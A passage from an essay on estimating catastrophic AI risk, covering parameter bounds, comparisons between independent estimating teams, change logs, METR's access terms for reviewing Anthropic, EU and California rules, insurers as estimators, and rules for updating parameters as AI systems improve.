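|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |

Raising each of the three parameters by a factor of about 1.7 closes the gap between 0.002 and 0.01, even though a fivefold gap seems comfortable. Someone who wanted the gap to look wide could leave the chance of success unchanged and lower the other two parameters.

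Bounds deal with this by giving each parameter a lowest and highest defensible value and carrying both through the calculation. With 100 to 400 attempts, a 0.0005 to 0.008 chance of success, and $250 million to $1 billion in damage per success, the damage lies between $12.5 million and $3.2 billion a year, which is a less satisfying answer than $200 million but probably a more honest one. The threshold falls inside that range, even though the chance of success never reaches 0.01.

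If the individual bounds hold, the bounds on the result hold too, however the parameters depend on one another. Bounds are also easier to disprove than a best guess. One well-documented year with 500 attempts refutes an upper bound of 400 but barely counts against an estimate of 200. But bounds can be very cautious. If the three upper bounds are 95th percentiles of independent parameters with similar, bell-shaped uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, their product is at about the 99.8th percentile of the result.

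Tests can sometimes supply a bound without any expert. If the true chance of success were 0.01, 300 independent attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time. A company that runs 300 realistic trials without a success therefore has decent evidence that the chance is below the tipping value. But trials are hard to make realistic, because real attackers choose their targets and learn from failure.

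### Several teams, one scenario

Bank supervisors compare banks by asking them all to assess the same portfolio. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published one such exercise in 2013, in which 32 large banks estimated the risk of a common set of borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but differed on how risky they were. For the most extreme banks, the differences could move a capital ratio of 10% by up to two percentage points in either direction.

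AI modellers could do the same with a company's team, a team of critics and a team with no obvious stake. Suppose the company's team estimates 100 attempts a year, a 0.001 chance that each succeeds and $500 million in damage per success, which comes to $50 million a year. The critics estimate 400 attempts, a 0.005 chance and $1 billion, which comes to $2 billion a year. The critics' result is 40 times higher because their estimate is 4 times higher for attempts, 5 times higher for the chance of success and 2 times higher for damage. This breakdown, which an average of the two results would hide, shows the teams that they disagree most about the chance of success, so they can look for a test that would narrow that gap.

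The teams have to be independent in practice. Anterola and colleagues took the structure of their cyber model from SaferAI's work, so agreement between the two models would be little evidence that the structure includes every route to harm. The teams should also submit the figures they use for real decisions. German banks' estimates were lower where they affected capital, and that difference would not have shown up in an exercise with nothing at stake.

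### Logs of old and new parameters

When a company updates its model and assesses a new AI system at the same time, readers can't tell which change moved the result. A log can separate them if the analyst runs both versions of the model on both systems. In this invented example, the parameters include the rules that turn a system's test scores into estimates:

| | Older AI system | Newer AI system |
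|---|---|---|
| Old parameters | $200 million | $600 million |
| New parameters | $60 million | $180 million |

A company that published only the current figure would report a fall from $200 million to $180 million. The log shows that the newer system tripled the risk and that new parameters cut the estimate by 70%. The cut may be right, but a reviewer knows to ask for the evidence behind it. The log should also break the 70% down by parameter, since one large correction backed by new data is more convincing than six small ones that all point the same way.

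The log should also cover thresholds. Anthropic's August report lists the company's changes to thresholds, coverage dates, redaction and review together, which makes them easy to find. For a reworded threshold, such as the one for automated research, a rating under both wordings can serve the same purpose as the table.

Reviewers can keep logs too. METR published both its original review of Anthropic's February report and the updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended that readers use the original. Readers can therefore see which criticisms disappeared after the company responded.

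### METR's terms with Anthropic

Outside reviewers can check all these rules, but the company usually decides what they see and may control what they publish. For the October 2026 review of the misalignment argument, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers adjusted some wording and improved a method in response to Anthropic's comments, but they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked the text.

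A veto over publication can matter even if it is never used, because a reviewer may soften a criticism to get it published. Readers also can't tell how many reviews never appeared. The October review was severe enough to suggest that neither softening nor suppression happened in this case, but readers had to infer this from its tone, and a milder review would have left them unsure.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its results. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can still require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

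In the November review, for example, METR saw a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers therefore know where evidence was removed, but they still can't judge that evidence.

In November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that Anthropic could keep the information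 from competitors without keeping it from parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. That distinction seems reasonable. METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Anthropic's own threshold is a doubling of progress, so the redacted evidence bears directly on whether the company had crossed it.

Some critics think better terms are not enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before the new terms, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's stated criteria for independence include holding no equity in the company,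 but friendship can influence judgment as well as money can. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison fails on the point Gyges stresses, because a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. Without the veto, Anthropic can no longer stop METR from publishing a harsh finding, but it could still end the arrangement afterwards.

Cotra thinks that talk of auditing is premature because nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Without agreed rules like the ones financial auditors use, a reviewer of loss-of-control risk mostly adds a second opinion, so she wants companies to publish the evidence and let other researchers argue about it. Anthropic replies to demands of this kind that some of the evidence would help malicious people or competitors. Both points can be right for different documents,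 and someone other than the company should probably decide which ones to publish.

### What the law requires

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Touzet and colleagues note that it explicitly calls for risk modelling. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may use numbers, a matrix or words, so a rating such as "low" can qualify. They must also define tiers of risk in advance, mainly by capability, and leave a safety margin. When they change their safety framework, they must record how and why. The Code calls for independent outside evaluators, except when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. Within the company, different people have to oversee risks, manage them and provide assurance about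 them.

California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that covers their thresholds and their use of outside assessors, and must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to it. They must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not require them to express the risk as a number or to hire an independent auditor. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Much motivated tuning would probably be exempt, because the person doing it believes the number.

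SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. Anterola and colleagues warn that this definition doesn't match annual estimates of cybercrime, which add up many incidents and include spending on defence. A modeller who compared the two directly could get a pass or a fail from the mismatch alone. For example, a thousand attacks that each do $2 million of damage cost $2 billion in total, but each one is far below the law's $1 billion threshold.

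By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to the publication Transformer in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, which would answer Gyges's objection that a company can dismiss its own reviewers.

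A rule requiring approval would reward low risk estimates. The regulator should therefore collect companies' estimates and parameters before the rule takes effect, so that it can see whether they fall afterwards.

### Insurers as estimators

Insurers seem like natural candidates for supplying the numbers, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk and lose customers if they overestimate it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. It recommends keeping the two groups independent, which is sensible because someone who has spent weeks making a disaster vivid may come to find it likely.

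Their precedent is a US government programme on terrorism insurance. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Insurers can evidently put figures on an event that has never happened, but here they were told to assume the attack occurred. For loss of control, the likelihood is harder to estimate than the losses. Each insurer also estimated losses on its own policies, so the answers aren't several estimates of the same quantity.

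An insurer's stake is also narrower than society's. Suppose a policy pays at most $500 million and the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year. The insurer expects to pay $5 million a year whether the catastrophe would cost $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has good reason to estimate the probability accurately but almost none to estimate the damage accurately. If the disaster would be large enough to bankrupt the insurer, it has less reason to estimate the probability accurately too.

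Competition can push the price too low, as the winner's curse can for banks. If five insurers make honest estimates of that $5 million, each typically wrong by a factor of two, the lowest is likely to be around $2.2 million. The developer will prefer that insurer. But a few insurers selling compulsory cover could gain from exaggerating the danger. A regulator that wants estimates from insurers should therefore collect every quote, including those the developer turned down, and ask for the probability and the damage separately.

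### When AI changes faster than the parameters

Parameters fixed in advance can go out of date, an obvious objection when AI changes every month. If the chance that an attack succeeds doubles every six months, a value fixed three months ago is too low by a factor of 1.4. That is smaller than the factor of two typical of honest errors in the earlier examples. But parameters that go out of date together are all wrong in the same direction, so their errors multiply, as they do when someone tunes several parameters the same way. With three such parameters, the result is too low by a factor of 2.8 after three months and 64 after a year.

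A team can avoid much of this by committing to a rule for updating the parameter instead of a fixed value. It might set the chance of success at 0.002 for an AI system that scores 40% on a test of attack skills, and double it for every further 20 points. A score of 80% then gives 0.008, and a score of 90% gives about 0.011, which is above the tipping value of 0.01. The estimate rises as AI systems improve, and nobody chooses it after seeing the new system. The pressure moves to the test score, so outsiders should run the test.

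Rules of this kind don't last long, because a test can't measure further progress once AI systems score near its maximum, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on one of Anthropic's tests. The plan should state the range of scores it covers and an expiry date. Once a system scores beyond that range or the date passes, the company has to make a new estimate before the next release decision. If it doesn't have time, it uses the upper bound, which gives it a reason to start the new estimate early.

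Incidents will sometimes force a change between scheduled updates. The team should then update the estimate promptly, whether it rises or falls, because applying increases immediately while delaying reductions would bias the estimates upward. It should put any extra caution into the decision rule, for example by requiring two consecutive results below the threshold before a company removes a safeguard.
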